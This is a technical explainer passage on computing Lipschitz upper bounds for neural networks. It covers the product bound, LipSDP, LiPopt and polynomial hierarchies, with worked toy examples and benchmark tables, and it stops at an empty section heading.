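# Computing Lipschitz bounds for larger neural networks with semidefinite and polynomial optimization

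## What a Lipschitz bound is and why tight ones are hard to compute for large networks

A Lipschitz bound for a neural network f is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is a valid but looser bound. Distances are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

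For a classifier, a bound L guarantees that the predicted class cannot change under any perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L), where m is the gap between the highest score and the next one. A bound ten times too large makes this certified radius ten times smaller, and a loose enough bound makes it too small to be useful. For a network that acts as a controller, L bounds the controller's gain, which engineers can use to prove that a feedback loop is stable. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) describes both uses and introduces LipSDP, the semidefinite program that most methods for larger networks build on.

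Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer, so practical methods compute upper bounds instead. The fastest bound to compute multiplies together one number per layer, and it is usually far too high. LipSDP gives a much tighter bound in polynomial time, but the computation grows so quickly with network size that it becomes too much for an ordinary laptop at a few thousand neurons.

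### The product bound and where it loses tightness

A feedforward network with l hidden layers maps an input x_0 = x to the output f(x) = W_{l+1} x_l + b_{l+1}, where x_k = φ(W_k x_{k−1} + b_k) is the output of hidden layer k. The W_k are weight matrices, the b_k are bias vectors, and the activation φ acts on each coordinate separately. The biases cancel when subtracting two values of the same layer before the activation, so they don't affect a bound that covers all inputs.

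The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, give the short proof. A linear layer has its largest singular value σ_max(W) as its constant, and ReLU, the activation max(0, x), has constant 1. Multiplying along the network gives the *product bound*:

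L ≤ σ_max(W_1) · σ_max(W_2) · … · σ_max(W_{l+1}).

A small network shows how much the product bound can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Let f(x) = W_2 ReLU(W_1 x) with W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = (1 2). With x = (u, v), this is f(x) = ReLU(2u) + 2 ReLU(v). The largest singular values of W_1 and W_2 are 2 and √5, so the product bound is 2√5, or about 4.47. The function is steepest where u and v are both positive. Its gradient there is (2, 2), so the Lipschitz constant is √8, or about 2.83. The product bound is 58% too high.

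The excess comes from treating the layers separately. W_1 stretches by its full factor of 2 only along the u direction, while W_2 stretches by its full factor of √5 only along (1, 2), which lies mostly in the other coordinate, so no single change of input is stretched fully by both layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) generalized this in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. They showed that the product bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the leading singular vector of one weight matrix onto the leading singular vector of the next, which is hard for an activation layer because it can only rescale coordinates. In an idealized case, where the leading vectors are random and the other singular values negligible, they showed that each activation layer makes the product bound too high by a factor of about π. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the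 bound would then be roughly 100 times too high.

The measured gaps are also large for trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on a two-dimensional dataset, where a grid search over inputs comes close to the true constant. With 4 layers, the product bound was 33.0 and the grid search found 6.56. With 10 layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, their layer-by-layer bound was 36 million. They thought this was probably far above the true value, but nobody could check this for a network of that size.

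### On/off patterns and the hardness of the exact constant

A ReLU neuron is on, with slope 1, when its input is positive, and off, with slope 0, when its input is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network is linear, and its Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) is

W_{l+1} D_l W_l ⋯ D_1 W_1,

where each D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm this matrix reaches over all inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved the corresponding statement for functions with kinks and several outputs, where the ordinary derivative does not exist everywhere.

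Which on/off patterns occur depends on the input in a complicated way. Scaman and Virmaux dropped that dependence and let each diagonal entry range freely over [0, 1]. The norm is convex in each entry when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every entry is 0 or 1, and it is enough to search over all on/off patterns. This maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and finding it is a polynomial optimization problem.

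The maximum over all activation patterns can exceed the true Lipschitz constant because some patterns are impossible. Jordan and Dimakis give an example, which they use to show how automatic differentiation goes wrong at a kink. The identity function equals 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At every nonzero x, exactly one of the two neurons is on and the slope is 1. The maximum also includes the pattern with both neurons off, which would give a slope of 2. PyTorch assigns ReLU the slope 0 at zero, so it returns 2 for the derivative at x = 0.

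The pattern maximum is exact for networks with one hidden layer, a single output and nonnegative output weights, a case described in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026). Once each output weight is absorbed into its neuron's weight vector w_i, the gradient is the sum of the w_i over the neurons that are on. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum, even if some patterns never occur. The toy network belongs to this family, with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) and longest sum (2, 2).

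The search is hard even in this case. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the 0/1 pattern, and maximizing such a function over a hypercube is a standard NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux proved their hardness theorem this way. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, showed that the decision version stays NP-complete when all output weights are 1 and each neuron has at most nine nonzero integer input weights.

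The problem remains hard even when the network has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer. Listing every linear region takes time that grows like n^(l·d), and no algorithm is essentially faster under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Das and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the nonnegative family in the Euclidean norm.

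Froese and colleagues report that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of 2, or even 1,000, of the true constant on every network. LipSDP and the methods based on it always give valid bounds but have no such guarantee of tightness, so researchers have to find out how tight the bounds are by experiment.

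### LipSDP: from one neuron to a matrix inequality

LipSDP represents the activation only by bounds on its slopes. An activation is *slope-restricted* on [0, 1] if the line between any two points on its graph has slope between 0 and 1. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet this condition. The interval is wider than necessary for sigmoid, since Luo and colleagues confirm that its slope never exceeds 1/4. Fazlyab and colleagues derived LipSDP for a general interval [α, β], so a user can choose [0, 1/4] for sigmoid instead.

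Consider one neuron under two different network inputs. Let a be the change in what enters the activation and b the change in what leaves it. Slope restriction means b = s·a for some s between 0 and 1, and therefore

b(a − b) = s(1 − s)a² ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the condition |b| ≤ |a|. The slope inequality is stronger because it also rules out activations that flip the sign of a change.

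Next, multiply each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight 2λ and add them up over a layer. Write Δ_k for the change in the output of layer k, so that the change entering the activations of layer k is W_k Δ_{k−1}. With the weights λ collected in a diagonal matrix Λ_k, the sum is

2 Δ_kᵀ Λ_k (W_k Δ_{k−1} − Δ_k) ≥ 0.

The entries of the Λ_k are the *multipliers*. The user or the solver chooses them, and the tightness of the bound depends entirely on this choice.

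The aim is a number γ for which ‖W_{l+1} Δ_l‖² ≤ γ‖Δ_0‖², because √γ is then a Lipschitz bound. It is enough to find multipliers for which

‖Δ_0‖² − ‖W_{l+1} Δ_l‖²/γ ≥ Σ_k 2 Δ_kᵀ Λ_k (W_k Δ_{k−1} − Δ_k)

holds for all vectors Δ_0, …, Δ_l, including combinations the network could never produce. For combinations it does produce, the right side is nonnegative, so the left side is too, and that is the claim.

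Both sides are quadratic in the Δ's, so the condition amounts to one symmetric matrix having no negative eigenvalue. The term 1/γ is not linear in γ, and semidefinite programs need linearity. The remedy is the *Schur complement*: a symmetric block matrix with blocks A, B, Bᵀ, C and with C positive definite has no negative eigenvalue exactly when A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ has none. Read from right to left, the identity trades the fraction for one extra block row and column. In the convention of Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, the outcome is this linear matrix inequality (LMI), with zeros in the empty places:

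```
⎡   I        −W_1ᵀ Λ_1                                    ⎤
⎢ −Λ_1 W_1     2Λ_1      −W_2ᵀ Λ_2                        ⎥
⎢            −Λ_2 W_2       ⋱           ⋱                 ⎥   ⪰ 0
⎢                           ⋱          2Λ_l    −W_{l+1}ᵀ  ⎥
⎣                                    −W_{l+1}      γI     ⎦
```

LipSDP minimizes γ over all nonnegative multipliers that satisfy this condition, and the bound is √γ. The matrix is block-tridiagonal because each layer shares a block only with its neighbours. Other papers write the condition differently. Fazlyab and colleagues flip the sign and call the squared bound ρ. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses multipliers twice as large and works with F = 1/γ.

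Two versions differ in how many multipliers they allow. LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, so that each Λ_k is a multiple of the identity. (The 2019 paper also proposed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but those do not give valid bounds.)

The derivation of LipSDP assumes only that every activation slope lies in [0, 1], so its bound covers every assignment of slopes, including patterns that no input can produce. The LipSDP-Neuron bound therefore cannot be lower than the maximum over all on/off patterns. For the identity function written with two ReLUs, no choice of multipliers can bring such a bound below 2.

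### Every feasible point is a certificate

Any nonnegative Λ_1, …, Λ_l and γ that together satisfy the LMI form a *feasible point*, and √γ is a Lipschitz bound for every feasible point. A method can therefore guess the multipliers, compute them from a formula, or stop an optimizer early. If the result satisfies the LMI, the bound is still valid, though it may be looser than the one optimal multipliers would give.

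The product bound corresponds to a feasible point of LipSDP-Layer. Syed and Hu note that this point sets Λ_k to the identity divided by σ_max(W_1)² ⋯ σ_max(W_k)², and γ to the square of the product bound. So the optimum of LipSDP-Layer is never worse than the product bound, and LipSDP-Neuron, which has more free variables, is never worse than LipSDP-Layer.

Checking a point does not require handling the large matrix in one piece. Applying the Schur complement from the top left corner downwards removes one layer at a time. Start with M_1 = I and compute

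M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k for k = 1, …, l.

If every M_k is positive definite, then by Syed and Hu's first theorem the smallest γ that these multipliers allow is σ_max(W_{l+1} M_{l+1}⁻¹ W_{l+1}ᵀ). No matrix in this recursion has a dimension larger than the width of the widest layer.

A numerical solver (Fazlyab and colleagues used MOSEK, a commercial solver) works in floating-point arithmetic and stops once the constraints hold to within a tolerance. The matrix it returns may have an eigenvalue slightly below zero, in which case the reported γ is slightly too small and is not, strictly, a proven bound. One can fix this by keeping the solver's multipliers, recomputing γ from the recursion while controlling rounding error, and confirming that every M_k is positive definite. Without that step, the bound holds only up to the solver's tolerance, which is enough for most engineering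 purposes but not for a proof.

### The toy network by hand

For the toy network W_1 W_1ᵀ = diag(4, 1), so with multipliers λ_1 and λ_2 the recursion has a single step:

M_2 = diag(2λ_1 − 4λ_1², 2λ_2 − λ_2²).

Since W_2 = (1 2), the smallest admissible γ is

γ = 1/(2λ_1 − 4λ_1²) + 4/(2λ_2 − λ_2²).

LipSDP-Layer requires λ_1 = λ_2 = λ, and M_2 is positive definite for λ between 0 and 1/2. The fraction for neuron 1 is smallest at λ = 1/4, while the fraction for neuron 2 keeps falling until λ = 1, which is out of range. The best compromise is near λ = 0.344, where γ is about 11.7 and the bound is about 3.42. Choosing λ = 0.3 gives a slightly looser but still valid bound of 3.47.

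LipSDP-Neuron optimizes a separate λ for each neuron. With λ_1 = 1/4 and λ_2 = 1, both fractions equal 4, so γ = 8 and the bound is √8 ≈ 2.83.

| Method | Multipliers | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | none needed | 2√5 ≈ 4.47 |
| LipSDP-Layer | λ ≈ 0.344 for both neurons | ≈ 3.42 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | λ_1 = 1/4, λ_2 = 1 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| Exact constant | – | √8 ≈ 2.83 |

LipSDP-Neuron gives the exact value in this example because the two neurons depend on different coordinates. Their weight vectors are therefore orthogonal, which makes the program exact for a network with one hidden layer and one output. In general, a gap remains between the LipSDP-Neuron bound and the exact value.

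The order of the three bounds holds in general, though, and the differences grow with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani ran all three methods on ReLU networks with random weights. For a network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, the product bound was 49.7, LipSDP-Layer gave 30.8 and LipSDP-Neuron gave 18.9. For one with 10 layers of 100 neurons, the bounds were much closer, at 4.14, 3.77 and 3.41. Random networks are limited evidence about trained ones, and on small networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), Xu and Sivaranjani found that the LipSDP variants gave nearly the same bounds.

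### What the semidefinite program costs

The LMI has one row for every neuron in the network, counting inputs and outputs, and LipSDP-Neuron has one unknown for every hidden neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani use the standard estimate that solving a semidefinite program with an A-by-A matrix and B unknowns takes on the order of A³ + A²B² operations. With n hidden layers of m neurons, A and B are both about nm, so the solver needs O(n⁴m⁴) operations. Doubling either the depth or the width multiplies that number by up to 16.

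That growth is steep but polynomial, so describing LipSDP as exponential in depth is imprecise. CPLip, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet that Fazlyab and colleagues used as a baseline, does scale exponentially with the number of layers.

Measured times grow somewhat more slowly than the estimate but still quickly become impractical. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipSDP-Neuron on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using networks with 80 neurons per layer. It took 44 seconds for 10 layers and 303 seconds for 20, and it exceeded their 15-minute limit at 30 layers. The 30-layer network has 2,400 hidden neurons, which is very small for an image classification network.

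Reducing the number of multipliers has limited benefit because the matrix stays the same size. For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer used one multiplier instead of 3,000 but still took 473 seconds.

Memory is also a limit. A network with 100,000 neurons leads to a matrix with 10 billion entries, which takes up 80 GB in double precision. Nearly all the entries are zero because only neighbouring layers share a block, but general-purpose interior-point solvers also work with inverse matrices, which are usually dense.

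## Bounding the Jacobian norm with linear programs: LiPopt

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant only in the Euclidean norm. Research on adversarial examples often uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate. A perturbation of size 0.1 in this norm can change every pixel of an image by up to 0.1. Multiplying a Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives a valid ℓ∞ bound, but for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this makes the bound 28 times as large.

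Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) considered such converted bounds too loose. Their paper, *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, introduced LiPopt, which computes ℓ∞ bounds directly. LiPopt solves a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Commercial solvers can handle far more unknowns in a linear program than in a semidefinite one. LiPopt came within 5% of the true constant on a pruned MNIST network, but on dense networks it runs out of memory or gives loose bounds at a few hundred neurons.

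### The Jacobian norm as a polynomial

For a network with l hidden layers and a single output, the Jacobian is one row, the gradient. Written as a column, it is

g = W_1ᵀ D_1 W_2ᵀ D_2 ⋯ D_l W_{l+1}ᵀ,

where the diagonal matrices D_k contain the activation slopes s. Like Scaman and Virmaux, Latorre and colleagues let every slope range freely over [0, 1].

The most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the output is the largest value of tᵀg over all directions t in the unit ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, each t_i can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The best choice is the sign of g_i, and the maximum is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This gives the bound

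L ≤ max { tᵀ W_1ᵀ D_1 W_2ᵀ D_2 ⋯ D_l W_{l+1}ᵀ : 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, ‖t‖ ≤ 1 }.

The expression inside the braces is a polynomial p in the slopes and the direction. When multiplied out, p has one term for each path from an input to the output. Each term contains the t_i of the path's input and the slope of every hidden neuron on the path, and its coefficient is the product of the path's weights, so p has degree l + 1. A dense network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons has 23.5 million such paths.

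No variable appears twice in the same term, so p is linear in each variable when the others are fixed. In the ℓ∞ norm, p therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1 and every t_i is −1 or 1. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) used this to compute the maximum by brute force for very small networks.

Latorre and colleagues assume that the activation is differentiable, with a derivative between 0 and 1. ELU and softplus meet this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a kink at zero. The bound still holds for ReLU because ReLU is slope-restricted on [0, 1]. Applying the slope restriction layer by layer gives f(x) − f(y) = W_{l+1} D_l W_l ⋯ D_1 W_1 (x − y) without using derivatives, where each D_i is a diagonal matrix with entries in [0, 1]. Wang and colleagues mention this argument and a second one that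 uses the generalized Jacobian studied by Jordan and Dimakis.

The method works for any norm whose unit ball can be described by polynomial inequalities. For ℓ∞ these are −1 ≤ t_i ≤ 1. For the Euclidean norm, or any ℓ_p norm with p an even integer, the single inequality Σ t_i^p ≤ 1 is enough. All the LiPopt experiments use ℓ∞. For a classifier, the single output can be the score of one class or, to certify a prediction, the difference between two classes' scores.

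### Certificates from products of constraints

A number λ is an upper bound on p exactly when λ − p is nonnegative for all allowed values of the variables. LiPopt proves this by writing λ − p in a form that is obviously nonnegative. Substituting t = 2u − 1 first brings all the variables into the interval [0, 1]. Call them x_1, …, x_n, where n is the number of inputs plus the number of hidden neurons. Both x_j and 1 − x_j are then nonnegative, and so is any product of such factors. If the identity

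λ − p(x) = Σ c_{αβ} · Π_j x_j^{α_j} (1 − x_j)^{β_j}

holds with nonnegative weights c_{αβ}, then λ is a proven upper bound.

Conversely, a theorem that goes back to Krivine (1964) guarantees that an identity of this kind exists for every λ strictly above the maximum of p. It has finitely many terms, although their degree may be high. LiPopt looks for the smallest λ for which such an identity exists with terms of degree at most a fixed k. Two polynomials are identical when all their coefficients agree, so the identity is equivalent to one linear equation in λ and c_{αβ} for each monomial. Minimizing λ subject to these equations is a linear program.

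Each k gives a valid bound, and raising k never increases it. The smallest usable k is l + 1, because products of lower degree cannot produce the highest terms of p. As k grows, the bounds converge to the maximum of p, which can exceed the true Lipschitz constant.

Linear hierarchies can converge to an optimum without ever reaching it, and Weisser, Lasserre and Toh (2016), in *Sparse-BSOS*, note that this happens even for a class of convex problems. LiPopt's hierarchy does reach the maximum, by degree n, because its polynomial p is linear in each variable. For each corner v of the cube, there is a degree-n product that equals 1 at v and 0 at every other corner. Weighting each product by λ − p(v) and adding them gives exactly λ − p. But this certificate has a term for each of the 2ⁿ corners, so it saves no work over checking every corner. LiPopt is therefore useful only if a much lower degree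 gives a good bound.

Solver tolerance is easier to handle here than in LipSDP. Every monomial lies between 0 and 1 on the cube, so a small difference between the coefficients of the two sides changes the polynomial's value by at most the size of that difference. To get a proven bound, one can set any slightly negative weights to zero and add the absolute values of the remaining differences to λ, provided that this last calculation controls its rounding error.

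### The toy network in the ℓ∞ norm

The toy network has the gradient (2s_1, 2s_2), so p = 2s_1 t_1 + 2s_2 t_2. With t_i = 2u_i − 1, this becomes

p = 4s_1 u_1 − 2s_1 + 4s_2 u_2 − 2s_2.

At degree 2, the four variables allow 45 products, counting the constant 1, and matching coefficients gives 15 equations. Two kinds of product are enough. Give 1 − s_i the weight a_i and s_i(1 − u_i) the weight b_i. The equations that matter are then

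- for the constant term, λ = a_1 + a_2,
- for s_i, 2 = b_i − a_i,
- for s_i u_i, −4 = −b_i.

They give b_i = 4, a_i = 2 and λ = 4, and the certificate is

4 − p = 2(1 − s_1) + 4s_1(1 − u_1) + 2(1 − s_2) + 4s_2(1 − u_2).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so 4 is an upper bound. When both inputs of the network are positive, the gradient is (2, 2) and its entries add up to 4, so the bound is exact.

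In this norm, the product bound multiplies each matrix's largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 for W_1 and 3 for W_2, giving 6. Converting the LipSDP-Neuron bound gives √2 · √8 = 4. This is also the exact value, but only because the two gradient entries are equal. The converted bound becomes looser as the gradient becomes more uneven.

### Program size and the sparse certificate

A product of degree at most k has up to k factors, chosen with repetition allowed from the 2n terms x_j and 1 − x_j. The number of such products is C(2n + k, k), which grows like nᵏ, and each product adds an unknown to the linear program. For an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the program has more than 1.5 million unknowns at degree 2 and more than 900 million at degree 3.

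To reduce this number, Latorre and colleagues use a sparse form of Krivine's theorem, adapted from Weisser and colleagues. It divides the variables into overlapping groups, called cliques, that together must cover all the variables. The polynomial p must be a sum of polynomials that each use variables from only one clique. It must also be possible to order the cliques so that the variables each clique shares with earlier cliques all lie inside a single earlier clique. Then every λ strictly above the maximum has a certificate in which each product uses variables from only one clique.

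LiPopt builds the cliques from the network's connections, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer. Each clique contains that neuron and every input and neuron with a path to it. Every path through the network includes exactly one neuron from the last hidden layer, so each term of p fits into one clique.

Latorre and colleagues estimate the number of products for several architectures. In the table, d = l + 1 is the depth and m is the width of the last hidden layer. The table omits constant factors.

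| Architecture | Largest clique | Products at degree k |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | q = 1 + all inputs and neurons before the last hidden layer | n · q^(k−1) |
| At most r incoming connections per neuron | r^d | m · r^(dk) |
| Two-dimensional convolutions, fixed number of channels | d³ | m · d^(3k) |

The estimate for r connections can be far too high because neighbouring neurons often share inputs. Convolutions have small cliques because each neuron depends only on a pyramid-shaped region of the layers below it.

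For a dense network, the saving is small. In the example with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, each clique contains all the inputs and one hidden neuron. The sparse certificate leaves out only products that involve more than one hidden neuron, which are about 1% of all products at degree 2 and 3.5% at degree 3.

Dense networks always satisfy the ordering condition, but pruned networks may not. The bound is still valid without the condition, because the products are nonnegative whichever variables they contain, but it may no longer converge to the maximum of p as the degree increases. Enlarging the cliques restores convergence but makes the linear program larger.

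### Results on sparse and pruned networks

Latorre and colleagues first tested LiPopt on random networks with one or two hidden layers, using a quad-core machine with 16 GB of memory. They varied the width and the number of connections per neuron, and averaged over ten networks for each setting. The true Lipschitz constants were unknown, so they compared each upper bound with a lower bound, the largest gradient norm at 50,000 random inputs.

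At the lowest possible degree, LiPopt was roughly as tight as a semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial problem. At one degree higher, it was tighter in every setting. The product bound was too large to fit in the plots, and so was the converted LipSDP bound for networks with one hidden layer. LiPopt's running time depended heavily on the number of connections, while the semidefinite relaxation's depended only on the number of neurons. As networks grew with a fixed number of connections per neuron, LiPopt became faster and tighter than the semidefinite relaxation.

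The largest network in these experiments was an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Latorre and colleagues removed 95% of its weights and retrained the rest, which preserved the test accuracy. If the pruning was even across layers, only about one in 400 of the 23.5 million paths from the inputs to the last hidden layer survived. For the score of the digit 8, sampling gave a lower bound of 84.2 on the Lipschitz constant. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4, compared with 98.8 from the semidefinite relaxation and 691.5 from the product bound. The degree-4 bound is therefore at most 5% too high. These bounds hold for the pruned network but not necessarily for the original one.

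LiPopt can also bound the Lipschitz constant over a small region of inputs. A pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as evaluating it once, bounds the values entering each activation. This narrows the interval for each slope, and rescaling the slopes back to [0, 1] gives a problem of the same form as the global one. On random networks, the resulting Lipschitz bounds were clearly lower than the global ones.

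### Results on denser networks

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, ran the LiPopt code on a laptop with 8 GB of memory as a baseline for their own semidefinite hierarchy. They kept the network size fixed and increased the number of nonzero weights. The table shows their results for single random networks, with solver times in brackets. A higher sparsity value means more connections.

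| Network | Sparsity value | Sampled lower bound | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 hidden neurons | 20 | 1.05 | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) |
| | 40 | 1.56 | 2.86 (10 s) | out of memory |
| | 60 | 1.65 | 3.85 (21 s) | out of memory |
| | 80 | 1.86 | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory |
| 40 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.56 (3.8 s) | 0.29 (322 s) |
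| | 40 | 0.48 | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (28,034 s) |
| | 60 | 0.61 | 3.01 (7.9 s) | out of memory |
| | 80 | 0.62 | 3.57 (6.3 s) | out of memory |

As connections were added, the degree-3 bound got further from the sampled value, and the degree-4 bound soon became impossible to compute. The longest successful run took nearly eight hours for a network with 50 hidden neurons. Runs that exceeded memory failed while the code was still building the linear program.

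Chen and colleagues also tried degree 3 on a dense MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, and LiPopt ran out of memory there too. This is unsurprising, because even the sparse certificate has about 1.9 billion products for this network, and storing one double-precision number for each would take 15 GB.

Wang and colleagues tested LiPopt on dense MNIST networks with one hidden layer, using a much larger machine with 258 GB of memory. They could only use degree 2, because a single bound at degree 3 was projected to take at least 200 hours even for a network with 8 hidden neurons. The table gives their results for the digit 8, with times averaged over the ten digits. The converted LipSDP column shows their Euclidean LipSDP results multiplied by 28. This assumes that both sets of results come from the same trained networks, as their comparison between the two norms implies.

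| Hidden neurons | Sampled lower bound | LiPopt, degree 2 | LipSDP × 28 | Product bound | LiPopt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.8 | 180.4 | 182.9 | 411.9 | 1,533 s |
| 16 | 175.2 | 259.4 | 246.4 | 578.5 | 1,572 s |
| 64 | 253.9 | 510.0 | 352.0 | 1,207.7 | 1,831 s |
| 128 | 266.2 | 780.5 | 425.7 | 2,004.3 | 2,055 s |
| 256 | 307.0 | 1,011.7 | 520.5 | 2,697.4 | 2,690 s |

From 16 neurons upwards, the converted LipSDP bound is lower than LiPopt's. At 256 neurons it is about half as large, and LipSDP was also faster, taking 758 seconds. So the conversion gives a tighter bound than degree-2 LiPopt on most of these dense, trained networks, although Latorre and colleagues found it too loose on their random ones.

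For 8 and 16 neurons, Wang and colleagues also tried every on/off pattern, and the maximum matched the sampled value. Letting the slopes vary freely therefore did not loosen the bound on these networks, and all of LiPopt's excess comes from stopping at degree 2. Trying every pattern was also much faster than LiPopt, taking less than 0.1 seconds for 8 neurons and 4.8 seconds for 16. LiPopt's time hardly depends on the number of hidden neurons because the 784 inputs account for most of the variables.

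### Why dense layers and depth remove the advantage

Density makes the low-degree bounds loose. For a network with one hidden layer, let A_ij be the coefficient of t_i s_j in p, which is the weight from input i to neuron j times the output weight of neuron j. Each product of degree 2 contains at most two variables, so a degree-2 certificate only tests the variables in pairs. Suppose every u_i and s_j is a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, and that u_i and s_j always agree if A_ij is positive and always disagree if it is negative. Any single pair of coins can behave this way, so each product of degree 2 has a nonnegative average, and the average of λ − p must be nonnegative too. The average of p is half the sum of all |A_ij|, so the degree-2 bound is at least that large.

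Usually no set of coins can behave this way for all the pairs at once. Two inputs might have to agree because of one neuron and disagree because of another. Ruling out such conflicts takes products of at least three variables. With fewer, the bound cannot fully account for positive and negative paths cancelling each other. Cancellation tends to matter more as a dense layer gets wider, and the measured gap widens accordingly. Between 8 and 256 neurons, LiPopt's bound grew by a factor of 5.6 and the sampled value by 2.3. In a sparse network, fewer pairs interact, and the higher degrees needed to detect the conflicts are feasible to compute.

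Wang and colleagues object that the polynomial formulation is too general. Polynomial problems over a cube include some that no polynomial-time method can approximate within any constant factor, unless P = NP. The problem for one hidden layer is easier. They prove that, for the ℓ∞ norm, a semidefinite program always comes within a factor of 1.783 of the maximum of p. LiPopt has no comparable guarantee at a fixed degree.

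Depth raises the minimum degree. The MNIST network with layers of 300 and 100 neurons needs degree 3 to get any bound, which would require about 2.2 billion products without pruning. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues got no LiPopt result for their networks with more than one hidden layer. The random network with 50 layers of 20 neurons, on which Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipSDP, would need products of degree 51.

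Convolutional networks are sparse by design, and Latorre and colleagues present them as a natural application, although their experiments did not include any. Their estimate of m · d^(3k) products grows polynomially in the depth d when the degree k is fixed. But k must be at least d, so the estimate is at least m · d^(3d), which is about 30 billion times m at depth 5.

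## Semidefinite polynomial hierarchies for ReLU networks

Chen and colleagues modified LiPopt's approach by describing the slopes of ReLU with polynomial constraints that include the network's input, which rules out many slope combinations that no input produces. They also bound the resulting problem with semidefinite programs instead of linear ones. Magron and Wang (2022) retell the method in a chapter of *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*. On a dense MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, where LiPopt ran out of memory, the method gave an ℓ∞ bound at most about 50% too high. The computation took more than three hours on a laptop.

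### ReLU and its slope as polynomial constraints

Let z be the value that enters a neuron. Then y = ReLU(z) exactly when

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0.

The equation forces y to be 0 or z, and the inequalities pick the larger of the two. The slope s has a similar description:

s(s − 1) = 0, (s − ½)z ≥ 0.

The equation forces s to be 0 or 1. The inequality then forces s = 1 when z is positive and s = 0 when z is negative. At z = 0 it allows both values.

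For one hidden layer, Chen and colleagues maximize the same polynomial as LiPopt, tᵀW_1ᵀD_1W_2ᵀ, but over the input x as well as the slopes s and the direction t, where z = W_1x + b_1. In deeper networks, the constraints on y link each layer's output to the next layer.

Because x is now a variable, restricting the inputs takes only one more constraint per coordinate. The inequality (x_i − c_i + ε)(x_i − c_i − ε) ≤ 0 keeps x_i within ε of a chosen centre c_i. LiPopt can only use such a restriction indirectly, by narrowing the slope intervals beforehand. For their global bounds, Chen and colleagues kept each coordinate of x within 10 of zero to avoid numerical problems, so these bounds strictly hold only inside that box, which contains every MNIST image.

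A network with one input and two neurons shows what the extra constraints can achieve. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

is zero between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 everywhere else. Its gradient is s_1 + s_2. The first neuron is on only for x ≥ 1 and the second only for x ≤ −1, so they are never on together and the Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP ignores the biases and covers the impossible pattern too, so its bound is at least 2. With the polynomial constraints, the maximum is 1.

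The description is still not exact at inputs where several neurons switch at once. For the identity function written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the gradient is again s_1 + s_2, and both neurons can be on at x = 0, so the maximum is 2. Chen and colleagues prove that the maximum is still a valid Lipschitz bound for any ReLU network. They warn against assuming the same for other functions with kinks. The map from x to max(x, x) is the identity, but if a programmer assigns max the gradient (0, 0) at ties, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 everywhere. Max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, therefore needs its own proof.

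### From points to moments

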